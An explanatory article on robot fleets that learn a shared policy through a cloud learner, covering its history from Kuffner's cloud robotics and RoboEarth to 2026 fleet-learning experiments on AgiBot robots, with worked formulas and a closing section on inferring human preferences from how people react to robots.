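# Robots that learn from people through a shared cloud

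## What robots share, and what the cloud does with it

In shared robot learning, many robots send records of their work to one remote computer system, which uses them to train the program that controls all the robots. It grew out of cloud robotics, which connects robots to data centres over a network so that they can use more memory and computing power than they carry. Warehouse arms, household machines and cars can all take part. Their records may show only objects, such as boxes and doors, or may also include the people who live and work around the robots, with their requests, corrections and complaints.

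Take a simple case. A household robot unloads a dishwasher, and a glass slips from its fingers and breaks. A few weeks later a robot of the same make, in another city, grips glasses lower down and closes its fingers more slowly. For the broken glass to have had any part in that, all of the following must happen:

1. The first robot records the attempt: camera images, joint positions, the commands to its motors.
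2. Someone or something marks the attempt as a failure.
3. The record leaves the house.
4. A central system trains on it, together with many other records, including some of glasses that did not fall.
5. The changed program reaches the second robot.
6. The second robot has a hand and a camera enough like the first one's for the change to help.

Marking the failure is hard. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes robot arms in a Google laboratory that graded their own attempts to pick things out of a bin. If the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart, the grasp counted as a success. To detect successful grasps of thin objects, the arm also dropped whatever it held, and the system compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop. A kitchen has no such test, and the best sign of a failure there may be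 a person shouting.

The broken glass would also have only a small effect on the new grip in the second city, which would be learned almost entirely from thousands of other objects. When the same researchers trained on roughly the first eighth of their data, the arms failed in 47.5% of 30 attempts; with all of it, they failed in 17.5%. The later data were also better, because the arms had improved by then, so the gain isn't due to quantity alone.

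### The working parts

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things in response. Its **policy** is the trained function that turns what it senses, and any instruction it receives, into movements. Roboticists write the policy as π_θ(u | o), the probability of taking action u given observation o. Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A **trajectory** is the time-ordered record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, (o₁, u₁, o₂, u₂, …).

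Many recent policies are **vision-language-action models** (VLAs), neural networks that take in images and a verbal instruction and output actions. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) used one of these, Google's RT-2, in a large experiment on pooled robot data. RT-2 outputs movements as text. A typical output is "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", where each number represents one of 256 steps along a dimension such as height, tilt or the opening of the gripper. Because the output is text, developers can start with a model already trained on images and writing from the web, then train it to write movements.

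A **fleet** is a group of robots that run the same policy, or versions of it, and send data to the same **cloud learner**, the system that trains the shared policy on the fleet's pooled data. The cloud learner sends new policies to the robots through an **update channel**. The **shared learning loop** is the whole cycle of acting, uploading, training and updating.

### Maps, recordings, updates, policies

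"Robots share what they learn" can mean four different things, and they differ in what leaves the building.

Maps and facts are the simplest things robots share. In 2010 James Kuffner, a roboticist then at Google, proposed that a robot could upload a picture of an object and download its name, mass, friction and instructions for grasping it. His *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* is a set of workshop slides, so this was a proposal, not an experiment. With such a database, if someone corrected the entry for wine glasses to specify a lower grip, every robot that looked it up could grip them lower without any training. A person could also read the entry or delete it.

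Raw recordings are whole trajectories. They are large and show whatever the camera saw, but a learner can later extract things from them that nobody had in mind when they were made.

A robot can also train on its own recordings and send in only the resulting change to θ, called a model update. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) did this with four arms that learned to open doors. Each arm's computer kept that arm's recordings and sent only updates to a central server. They did this to save bandwidth, since the updates were typically much smaller than the images. Federated learning also shares model updates instead of raw data, often to protect privacy.

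A finished policy is a complete set of parameters, ready to run. O'Neill and colleagues put theirs online for any laboratory to download. Anyone who installs such a policy gets the skill but not the recordings used to train it. They cannot look up what it has learned about wine glasses, because that knowledge is spread through the same parameters the policy uses for cups and door handles.

In the simplest version of the shared learning loop, robots upload recordings to the cloud and download finished policies. A company that says its robots "share only what they have learned" could mean any of the four versions, so customers should ask which one.

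### Learning there, running here

Where a policy learns and where it runs are separate choices. In one experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained two policies centrally on pooled data. They ran the smaller one, built on a 35-million-parameter design called RT-1, on a computer beside the robot, and the larger one, built on RT-2, on a cloud service that the robot queried over the network. Depending on the robot, the policies had to deliver between 3 and 10 actions a second.

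Conversely, a robot can send every camera image to a data centre and get every movement back without contributing to anyone's training, if the operator discards the images. Kuffner wanted this kind of "offloading" to make robots cheaper and lighter, with longer battery life. A robot can also train and run entirely on its own hardware.

Whether a robot runs its policy locally or in the cloud affects both reliability and privacy. If the network fails, a robot that runs its policy locally can keep working, while one that depends on a remote policy has to stop or fall back on something simpler. A cloud-run robot also sends pictures out of the house the whole time it works, even if nobody trains on them, so a promise not to train on household data doesn't guarantee that the data stay in the house. A locally run robot may send nothing during the day and then upload everything at night.

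### What does not count

People often mistake teleoperation, swarm robotics and ordinary software updates for shared learning. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and sees through its cameras. The robot doesn't keep the operator's skill unless somebody records the session and trains on it, which often happens. In swarm robotics, each robot follows local rules and reacts to its neighbours, with no central controller. A swarm can coordinate well without any robot's policy changing. An ordinary software update may arrive through the same channel as a new policy, but engineers wrote its contents.

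The test for shared learning is whether a central learner uses one robot's records to change another robot's policy. Three machines illustrate this process.

If a robot vacuum uploads a map of the flat and the map only appears on the owner's phone, this is storage. Merging maps from several robots is sharing, and it can take substantial computation in the cloud. *Cloud-based Collaborative 3D Mapping in Real-Time with Low-Cost Robots*, by Mohanarajah, Usenko and colleagues, describes a system in which robots send selected camera frames to a data centre, which merges their maps and sends corrected positions back. But this doesn't change any robot's policy. The vacuum passes the test only if its maker trains a model on images from many homes, for example to steer around cables, and sends the trained model to the robots.

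Cars have long drawn on shared facts. The Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*, for example, describes Google's self-driving car combining the company's maps and street images with data from its own sensors. A fleet that uploads near-misses is sharing trajectories, such as those of a car and a cyclist who swerved. This is shared learning in the full sense if a cloud learner trains the driving policy on those trajectories, but not if engineers watch the clips and rewrite a braking rule by hand, because then the engineers did the learning.

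The third robot learns only at home, from one family, and uploads nothing. It may learn more about that family than the vacuum or the car learns about anyone, but it still fails the test. Its maker may have trained its starting policy on many other people's records, in which case the robot benefits from pooled data without contributing any.

### From 2010 to 2023

Kuffner had worked at the University of Tokyo, and his slides refer to small humanoids built there in the 1990s whose high-level software ran outside the body. He added the idea that the remote software could serve all robots at once. He proposed a shared knowledge base, a reusable library of skills, and "data-mining the history of all cloud-enabled robots". The knowledge was to come from the robots' own histories, and people hardly figure in the plan as a source. Later writers, among them Rapyuta Robotics in *Cloud Robotics* (2020),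 credit him with coining the term "cloud robotics" that year.

RoboEarth, a project that the European Union funded from 2009 to 2013, built a shared knowledge base for robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects, a robot would download what others knew about a task, translate it to its own hardware, improve it by practice and upload it again. The central item was the "action recipe", a general description of a task. CORDIS's *A new world wide web strictly for robots* explains that recipes did not depend on any one machine, and that a separate layer of software turned them into a particular robot's movements. The receiving robot still had to translate and adapt each recipe, so the project's slides (RoboEarth, 2013) oversell the idea when they illustrate it with the scene in *The Matrix* where an operator loads a helicopter-flying program into Trinity's brain. Information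 Today's *Internet for robots* describes the database as holding knowledge from both robots and humans, though this meant machine-readable knowledge, not records of people's behaviour.

At first RoboEarth only stored information for robots to look up. Its cloud engine, Rapyuta, also let them run heavy processing remotely, which Robohub's *Rapyuta* calls the missing piece. According to *RoboEarth tested in life-like scenario* (Payne, 2014), four robots were to use the system in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven in January 2014, with tasks that included serving drinks to patients.

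Five months later the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank presented Pepper, a talking humanoid for the home, priced at 198,000 yen plus subscriptions. In SoftBank's launch slides (2014), a "Private AI" would learn the family's habits and likes, and a "Cloud AI" would "share collective wisdom worldwide". The robot would record intensively when emotions ran high and more simply the rest of the time. In one example, it tells a mother that her child smiled a lot at story time. Light Reading's *SoftBank Launches $2K Personal Robot That Feels Emotions, Evolves* quotes SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, as telling the press, "Anything good is going to be collected, collective wisdom, learned by everyone", and reports that he also promised to protect privacy.

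The announcement doesn't specify whether recordings of the family, updates, or only finished behaviours would pass from the private part to the cloud. Without that detail, Son's two promises remain in tension. All of this was also still only planned. SoftBank's (2014) press release from the same day describes learning from daily interactions as "being planned" for the start of sales, eight months later. Pepper matters to this history because it was meant to learn from people who were not trying to teach it anything.

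Google's researchers made modest claims for their 2016 experiments, in which robot arms learned from pooled data and used what they learned to collect more. Levine and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and pooled about 800,000 grasp attempts. The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The researchers retrained the shared network four times during the collection, and the arms continued with the newest version each time. In the final test on unfamiliar objects, the system failed in 20% of 100 attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system. People supplied no examples, but they decided what counted as a grasp, switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. The researchers expected shared data from robots working in the real world to be the best training material.

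Later that year, robots learned to open doors. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes one version of this work, in which robots sent records of their actions and outcomes to a central server, the server improved the network, and each robot downloaded a new copy at regular intervals. No one showed these robots how to open a door. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) reports that two of them learned in about two and a half hours and then succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts.

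Yahya and colleagues instead began with human teaching. An instructor led each of their four arms through the motion by hand, and the arms then practised on doors with different handles while sharing updates. The resulting policy opened a door with a handle new to all four arms, in most positions. It still worked a little over half the time when the researchers moved one camera by 4 or 5 centimetres. A policy trained on one robot and one door failed both tests. The two experiments set different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much human teaching is worth. Yahya and colleagues do show the value of variety, though their method assumed nearly identical arms.

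In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill and colleagues converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories to one format. The collection contains more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. Their experiments used data from nine types of arm, aligned only roughly. Each policy received one camera view and controlled the hand with the same set of seven numbers, but identical values could produce very different motions on different robots.

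Pooling the data still helped, with exceptions. On five tasks with little data of their own, the smaller policy's average success rate was 50% higher than that of the models the original laboratories had built. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the smaller policy got worse. Its success rate on Google's own robot fell from 92% to 73%, and only the much larger RT-2 version avoided a drop. On skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, Google's robot succeeded 27.3% of the time with a policy trained on its own data and 75.8% with one trained on the pooled data. Without the one dataset that contained those skills, the figure dropped to 42.8%, so a good part of the gain came from the other robot's data.

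Much of that experience came from people. The policies learned largely by imitating demonstrations, and many of the trajectories were recorded while a person deliberately steered a robot to demonstrate a task. The laboratories had made these recordings for their own studies, and the project collected them afterwards and released the result as a download. Systems that used a fleet's everyday work to train the next version of its own policy came later, in 2025 and 2026.

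## How a fleet trains one policy from its pooled experience

Three projects from 2026 connected groups of identical robots to a central learner that kept improving their policy as they worked. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) in the spring and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) in October. All three used two-armed robots from AgiBot, a Chinese company, for set jobs such as restocking shelves, folding T-shirts and packing phones into boxes.

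Each project started from a VLA that had already learned from human demonstrations. Skilled operators seldom get into the awkward positions that a half-trained policy does, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them. When the policy drifts slightly off course, it encounters situations unlike its training data, makes bigger mistakes and drifts further. Roboticists call this mismatch distribution shift, and collecting data from the policy's own attempts is one way to reduce it.

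### One turn of the loop

SOP stands for Scalable Online Post-training. In its main experiment ten robots shared one policy: four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. One turn of the loop went like this:

1. A robot runs its newest copy of the policy, which sends commands to its joints 30 times a second. A program on site stores the images, joint readings and actions. If a person takes over, it stores that person's actions too.
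2. When the attempt ends, the program uploads the whole recording to cloud storage and posts a notice in a queue. The storage system accepts a complete recording or nothing, so a dropped connection can't leave half an attempt in the pool.
3. The cloud learner reads the notice and adds the recording to the online buffer, which holds the fleet's new work. A separate offline buffer holds older human demonstrations and doesn't change.
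4. The learner draws a batch of examples from both buffers and adjusts the policy's parameters.
5. After every 25 training steps, the learner publishes the new parameters. The robots fetch them and switch over between attempts, never in the middle of one.

Pan and colleagues kept the language part of the model fixed during this training and sent out only the parts that changed, about 780 megabytes each time. Delivery typically took seconds to tens of seconds.

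That figure covers only the last step in passing one robot's experience to another. In the tests, a robot had up to 500 seconds to fold a T-shirt. If it slips in the first minute, it sends the recording only after the attempt ends. The learner then has to train on that recording, and the receiving robot has to finish what it is doing.

### What goes into a batch

With observations o (now including the instruction) and actions u as before, the update rule is:

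θ ← arg min_θ E_(o,u)∼ξ [ L(π_θ; o, u) ]

Here ξ is the batch of recorded examples, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the policy's output gets further from the training method's target. E is the average over the batch, and "arg min" means the parameters θ that make this average smallest. In practice, each training step moves θ only slightly toward those values. SOP doesn't specify L, so developers can use different learning methods.

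The batch itself follows two rules. Every task gets an equal share, 1/M for M tasks, however many robots work on it. Within a task, the share of new fleet data is:

ω = exp(α · l_on) / [ exp(α · l_on) + exp(l_off) ]

Here l_on is the average loss on the fleet's new recordings over the last 200 training steps, and l_off is the same average for the old demonstrations. The factor α is greater than 1 and shifts the choice towards new data. The learner keeps ω between 0.2 and 0.8.

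Suppose α is 1.5 and the loss is 0.4 on both new and old data. New data then make up 55% of that task's examples. If the robots run into trouble and the loss on new data doubles to 0.8, the share rises to 69%. At a loss of 1.6 the formula gives 88%, which is capped at 80%. The learner therefore trains more on new data when the policy predicts them badly, but at least a fifth of the examples are always old.

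### Imitating people who take over

The simplest method to plug in is HG-DAgger, short for human-gated dataset aggregation. A person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail, and the policy trains to imitate what the person did. The corrections start from the bad positions the policy reached, which ordinary demonstrations miss. An earlier system, Fleet-DAgger, organised such help for many robots at once. Pan and colleagues call it the closest forerunner of SOP, but say that it learned one task at a time and was not designed for large VLAs.

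Data from takeovers is messy because the operator may hesitate or jerk the arm when grabbing control. Yu and colleagues, who used HG-DAgger to prepare their policies, therefore discarded the first moments of each intervention.

With HG-DAgger inside SOP, the ten robots reached success rates between 94% and 98% on the three kinds of job after three hours of work. Pan and colleagues also compared fleet practice with more demonstrations, using weaker starting policies trained on half of their data. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time. The smaller experiments used up to four robots, so the fleet may have put in about 12 robot-hours, but the advantage over demonstrations is still large.

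### Learning from good and bad attempts

A fleet mostly records the policy's own attempts, both successful and failed. Reinforcement learning uses the outcomes of those attempts. RECAP, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced with its π*0.6 model, does this by labelling actions. A second network, the value function, predicts how well an attempt will turn out. An action has a positive advantage if things go better after it than the network predicted. The policy trains on recorded actions labelled as high or low advantage, and when it controls a robot, it receives the "high" label as part of its input.

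In SOP's version of RECAP, the robot draws its actions from this distribution:

π̂(u | o) ∝ π(u | o) · [ π(u | o, I) / π(u | o) ]^β

I is the label for a better-than-expected action. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π(u | o, I), the policy's output when it receives the label. A larger β exaggerates the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour. Pan and colleagues used β = 1 while collecting data and 1.5 to 2.5 in tests.

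*Learning while Deploying* uses a critic, a network Q(o, u) that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success in the end. This is hard to learn for a job like brewing tea, which takes three to five minutes and earns a reward of 1 only if it ends well. An early bad grip on the teapot may ruin the pouring much later. Wang and colleagues therefore train the estimate for each short run of H movements towards a target that depends on what comes next:

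y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ( V(o′) )

The reward r is almost always 0 until the end, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later success. V(o′) is the spread of values that the critic gives to actions recorded in situations like the next one, o′. Quant_τ picks a point in that spread. If five recorded continuations have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, then τ = 0.6 gives 0.4 and τ = 0.8 gives 0.8. Once the critic assigns a high value to the last pour, which leads to success, it can do the same for the movement before it, and so on back to the grip.

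A high τ assumes that the robot will continue well, which can make the critic too hopeful. The method lowers τ when the spread is wide, and in one training run it averaged 0.52, close to the middle. The policy then moves towards:

π*(u | o) ∝ π_β(u | o) · exp( Q(o, u) / λ )

The reference policy π_β is trained to imitate demonstrations, and λ sets how strongly the critic's scores can shift the learned policy away from it. With λ = 0.1, the probability of an action that scores 0.9 is multiplied by about 2.7 relative to that of an action that scores 0.8. An action that the reference policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

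Wang and colleagues ran 16 robots on eight tasks, four with groceries and four longer ones (making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes). Each method had four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. Their method scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.76 for the policy that had only imitated demonstrations and 0.85 for both HG-DAgger and RECAP. The 0.95 combines two measures, although the paper's summary calls it a success rate. Grocery attempts either succeeded or failed, but the long tasks allowed partial credit, with half a point for a step that needed one retry or came out slightly wrong. The robots' 0.91 on the long tasks is therefore an average score, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

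### Using a failure to find the right success

Yu and colleagues wanted to stop relying on human corrections as the fleet grew. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, the policy imitates only the fleet's own successful attempts. Failed attempts serve as search queries to find the stretches of successful work most relevant to what went wrong. If a robot dropped a glass, for example, the search would look for moments when other robots had held on to theirs, and the policy would learn from those.

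When an attempt fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds from near the end of the recording, skipping the last third of a second because the operator may have marked the failure late. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and joint positions, then compares the clip with every successful attempt in the pool.

Two robots rarely move at the same speed, so the comparison has to allow for stretching. Let d(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the failure and frame j of a success, and D(i, j) the lowest total distance for matching all failure frames up to i, with frame i matched to j. Then:

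D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j−2) }

Each failure frame after the first must match a success frame one or two places after the previous match. The first match can be with any success frame, so D equals d in the top row. The invented example below has three failure frames and five success frames. Each cell gives the distance d, then the total D, and a dash marks a cell that no allowed match can reach.

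| | Success 1 | Success 2 | Success 3 | Success 4 | Success 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Failure 2 | 5 → – | 3 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 7 |
| Failure 3 | 6 → – | 5 → – | 3 → 10 | 2 → 7 | 1 → 3 |

The distance between failure frame 2 and success frame 4 is 1. The match could come from success frame 3, with a total of 3, or from success frame 2, with a total of 1. Using the smaller total gives D = 1 + 1 = 2. For failure frame 3 and success frame 5, the distance is 1 and the earlier totals are 2 and 5, so D = 1 + 2 = 3, the lowest total in the bottom row. Tracing it back gives success frames 2, 4 and 5. The match skips frame 3 because the successful robot moved more slowly at first. Dividing the total by the number of failure frames, 3, gives a cost of 1.

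The system keeps the ten successful attempts that match most closely, extends each matching stretch by a second on either side, and makes training more likely to use those actions. A new run of actions starts with a weight of 0.5. After each search, the learner multiplies every weight by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 for actions inside a retrieved stretch. After one search, a new run has a weight of 1.44 if it was fully retrieved and 0.44 if it was outside the matches, so training draws the retrieved run about three times as often.

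On phone packaging with 16 robots, Yu and colleagues measured 86.7% success with this search and 64.2% without it, when training drew evenly from all successes. The starting policy had scored 79.2%, so training without the search made it worse. This seems to conflict with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that copying all successes equally improves a policy and that good retrieval improves it further. However, the theorem covers a single small training step on the current policy's own successes, while a full run takes many steps and uses recordings from older versions. Removing the extra second on either side of each match cut success to 57.5%, no better than without the search.

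Sending out a new policy every 500 training steps worked best. Success fell to 80.0% with 1,500 steps between updates and to 75.0% with 100. The researchers suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

The projects don't show which learning method is best, because each team built its own versions of the rival methods. HG-DAgger beat RECAP in SOP's tests, most clearly on groceries. The two tied on average in *Learning while Deploying*, where RECAP was better at tea and HG-DAgger at packing shoes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, RECAP reached only 75.0% on phone packaging, but they gave it one round of training, and the original method uses several. RECAP also learned from 1,436 attempts, while the largest Collective Experience Learning run collected 9,834.

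### What more robots add

Pan and colleagues trained a grocery-restocking policy with one, two and four robots. One robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. They call this scaling near-linear, but with perfectly linear scaling four robots would have needed only 43.4 minutes. The four robots together used about 287 minutes of robot time, 65% more than the single robot. A company in a hurry would still use four robots, because after three hours their policy succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the one-robot policy.

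The October experiments were much more extensive. Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five jobs, with fleets of different sizes, and tested each policy 120 times on two robots that weren't used in training.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
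| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

The smallest fleet left the policy worse than it began on all five tasks. For flowers and clothes, the drop was two or three successes out of 120 attempts, which could be chance. For phone charging and phone packaging, the drop was far too large to be chance. Eight robots were still too few for stool assembly and phone packaging, where success ended at 75.0% and 70.8%. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not have enough varied successes to match its failures.

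The returns from adding robots also shrink. On phone packaging, success was 92.5% with 32 robots, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The last increase, from 114 to 118 successes in 120 attempts, could be due to chance.

Each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots collected roughly six times as much data as 16. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well. SOP's comparison has the same limitation. A fleet gathers data faster, but neither study isolates the benefit of having many different robots.

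The policy controlling the 96 robots ran in a data centre. Each robot sent its camera images there and waited, usually about a fifth to a quarter of a second, for its next movements. During one working day, a fault stopped some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Because the other robots carried on, the fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimate that a system that waited for every robot to finish before each update would have collected a third as many attempts.

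### Does every robot know what one has learned?

A lesson taught to one robot may not work equally well on others. Yu and colleagues used HG-DAgger on a single robot and tried the resulting policy on two others of the same model. The policy improved on the flower and clothes tasks, but its success rate fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% on phone charging. With corrections from four robots, the success rates on those last two tasks were 80.0% and 59.2%.

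The researchers suspect that the policy overfit to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They don't report how it performed on the robot it learned from, so poor training may explain some of the collapse. Either way, what the policy learned from one robot did not transfer to identical robots on these tasks, and training on data pooled from several robots fixed much of the problem.

With enough robots in the pool, a policy transfers well to other robots of the same model. The final policies succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on machines that had contributed no data. But robots running the same policy can still differ in skill. One phone-charging policy, trained with corrections from eight robots, succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. During the 96-robot day, some machines succeeded at most of their attempts while others failed at most of theirs.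 A likely cause is small differences in calibration and wear, which remain after a robot downloads the shared policy.

Transferring a policy to another kind of robot is a different problem. The policies in the October study output commands for the joints of one AgiBot model, and Yu and colleagues leave mixed fleets to future work. O'Neill and colleagues had earlier pooled data from nine types of robot arm, with encouraging but uneven results.

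"All robots know" is also misleading because it suggests that knowledge only accumulates, when neural networks can lose old skills as they train on new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. SOP and *Learning while Deploying* guard against it by mixing old data into every stage and freezing part of the model. Their policies performed several jobs well at once, but the tests covered only jobs in the training mix, so they can't show whether the policies lost other skills. Pan and colleagues list learning new skills without forgetting as an open question. In Collective Experience Learning, each job has its own policy, so the 96 robots that learned to pack phones did not learn to fold clothes from the robots that did. Old successes also drop out of the pool as new ones arrive.

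### The work that people still do

Collective Experience Learning doesn't need people to steer the robots during the final stage of training, but operators still marked every attempt as a success or failure, put the scene back in order and watched for danger. On the 96-robot day, they had about 24 attempts a minute to mark. *Learning while Deploying* and SOP with HG-DAgger also needed someone ready to take over. A "success" label here means only that the robot met the experimenters' checklist, which may not reflect what a person wants.

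Most of the improvement on phone packaging also came before the robots began to learn from one another. After training on ordinary demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Human corrections from 978 attempts raised that to 79.2%. People controlled the robot for more than half of the recorded time in those attempts. The fleet's own experience then added the last 19 percentage points.

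Some of the reported speed also depends on human work. SOP roughly doubled attempts per hour, but that figure excludes the time people spent resetting the scene. Each laundry test began with one crumpled T-shirt already within the robot's reach.

### Test benches, kitchens and AgiBot

AgiBot's announcement, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), describes an imaginary kitchen robot that brews tea in the morning, makes juice in the afternoon and mixes cocktails at night, in a house where the counter is a little higher than in the laboratory. The experiments behind it used three robots for each drink and trained evaluators to score the steps. None of the three papers reports trials in anyone's home. "Deployment" in their titles and summaries means robots practising chosen jobs under supervision, with varied objects and some disorder, but without children, pets or owners who change their minds.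 Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety, which matters more when one faulty update can reach a whole fleet.

AgiBot has a stake in all three results. Most *Learning while Deploying* authors work at its Finch group, and at least eight of them also co-wrote the SOP paper, whose project page is on AgiBot's website. The October study's authors come from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, which built the computing system for the experiments. AgiBot sells robots, so it gains if each additional robot makes the others better. A test on another make of robot, by a team without that interest, would be worth more than a fourth study from these groups.

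The October study offers a partial check on SOP because it includes its own version of HG-DAgger for fleets. Going from one robot to four helped on all five tasks, which is consistent with SOP. The gains soon ran out beyond four robots. When the fleet grew from eight robots to 16, phone packaging rose only from 65.0% to 67.5%, and stool assembly fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots at once.

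## Learning what people want from how they treat robots

The operators in AgiBot's experiments marked each attempt against a checklist, but people at home tell a robot what to do, grab its arm, thank it, swear at it or quietly redo its work. A company could upload records of all this and train on them. So far, fleets such as the one in *SOP* have used little of it beyond supervisors' takeovers. Training on the rest would aim to teach robots what people want as well as how to do a job. Most of the evidence on the results of such training comes from chatbots, because their makers have already tried it.

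### What each signal is evidence of

| Signal | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: someone steers the arm through loading a dishwasher | A skill, in one version that works | The best way to do the job, or how another household wants it done |
| Intervention: someone seizes the arm as it nears a vase | What the person feared at that moment | Whether they approved of everything before it |
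| Success label: someone marks the job as done | Whether the result met the labeller's standard | Whether the household liked how the robot did it |
| Spoken command: "Leave that alone" | What the speaker wants now | What they will want tomorrow, or what others in the house want |
| Praise or complaint | A preference and a mood, mixed together | Which of the robot's actions caused it |
| Unprompted behaviour: someone cooks while the robot's cameras run | A habit | Whether the person likes the habit or wants a robot to copy it |

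Unprompted behaviour is plentiful but hard to use. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes ordinary demonstrations, where a person enters the actions directly, from "demonstrations without actions", where a robot only observes a person's body movements. A recording of someone wiping a table contains no motor commands for a robot to copy, and it doesn't show whether the person likes tables wiped that way or was in a hurry.

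One way to get from behaviour to wants is to treat everything a person does around a robot as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit demonstrations, corrections, commands, praise and even the off switch into one formula:

P(c | r, C) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ_(c′∈C) exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) )

C is the set of options the person had, and c is the one they took. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and r is the reward, or how much the person wants that behaviour. β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose the worse one. The robot starts with several guesses about r and shifts its belief towards those that make the observed choice likely.

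Suppose a robot is rolling towards a bedroom and the father switches it off instead of letting it continue. The robot considers two guesses equally likely: entering is worth either −2 or +1 to him, while standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, he would switch it off 88% of the time under the first guess and 27% under the second, so the robot's belief that he dislikes it entering rises from 50% to 77%. With β = 5 it rises to 99%, and with β = 0.1 only to 54%. How much the robot infers from the same button press therefore depends heavily on β, which the designers chose.

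Perhaps the father was on the phone and wanted quiet. If so, the robot has drawn a conclusion about bedrooms from an event that was about noise. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may be wrong about which options a person had in mind, because it doesn't see them.

### The argument for pooling

The case for training on everyone's reactions runs like this:

1. People's behaviour around robots reveals what they want.
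2. One person's behaviour is a poor guide, but the errors cancel across many people.
3. So a policy trained on the pooled records learns what people want.

Chatbot makers usually pay annotators to judge answers by written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these annotators may not share users' priorities. The same could be true of robot operators in a test hall, who don't have to live with the result.

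The first premise is weak when people give no clear sign that a robot has made a mistake. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a social robot called Furhat. Its scripts included deliberate mistakes, such as interruptions and irrelevant comments. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to record whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one in 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges. Software that analysed their faces did barely better than chance at identifying those exchanges. Human raters who watched the videos caught only about half of the deliberate mistakes.

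The software did recognise confusion in short clips of people with exaggerated expressions, so the main difficulty was that people who noticed a mistake often didn't show it. Software that also analysed what people said might do better. But a company that treats the absence of a complaint as approval would often be wrong.

Interventions are more deliberate, but they also depend on more than whether the robot is making a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the people and 25% for the other half. People supervising the bad robot tended to withhold corrections that it needed, while those with the good robot were more likely to correct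 it when it was about to succeed anyway. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to trust a good robot too much.

The participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay, but it followed a fixed script. Owners at home have different incentives, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Its direction matters for methods such as HG-DAgger, which learn from takeovers, because supervisors may give a robot the least help where it performs worst.

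### Which errors cancel

Random errors cancel out as the cloud learner averages over more households. If each household's reaction is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 units, the average over 100 households is typically off by 0.2, and over 10,000 households by 0.02. But if people also hide half of their annoyance, so that every reaction looks 0.5 units too favourable, averaging doesn't reduce that error. The learner's estimate is still about 0.5 units too favourable with 10,000 households.

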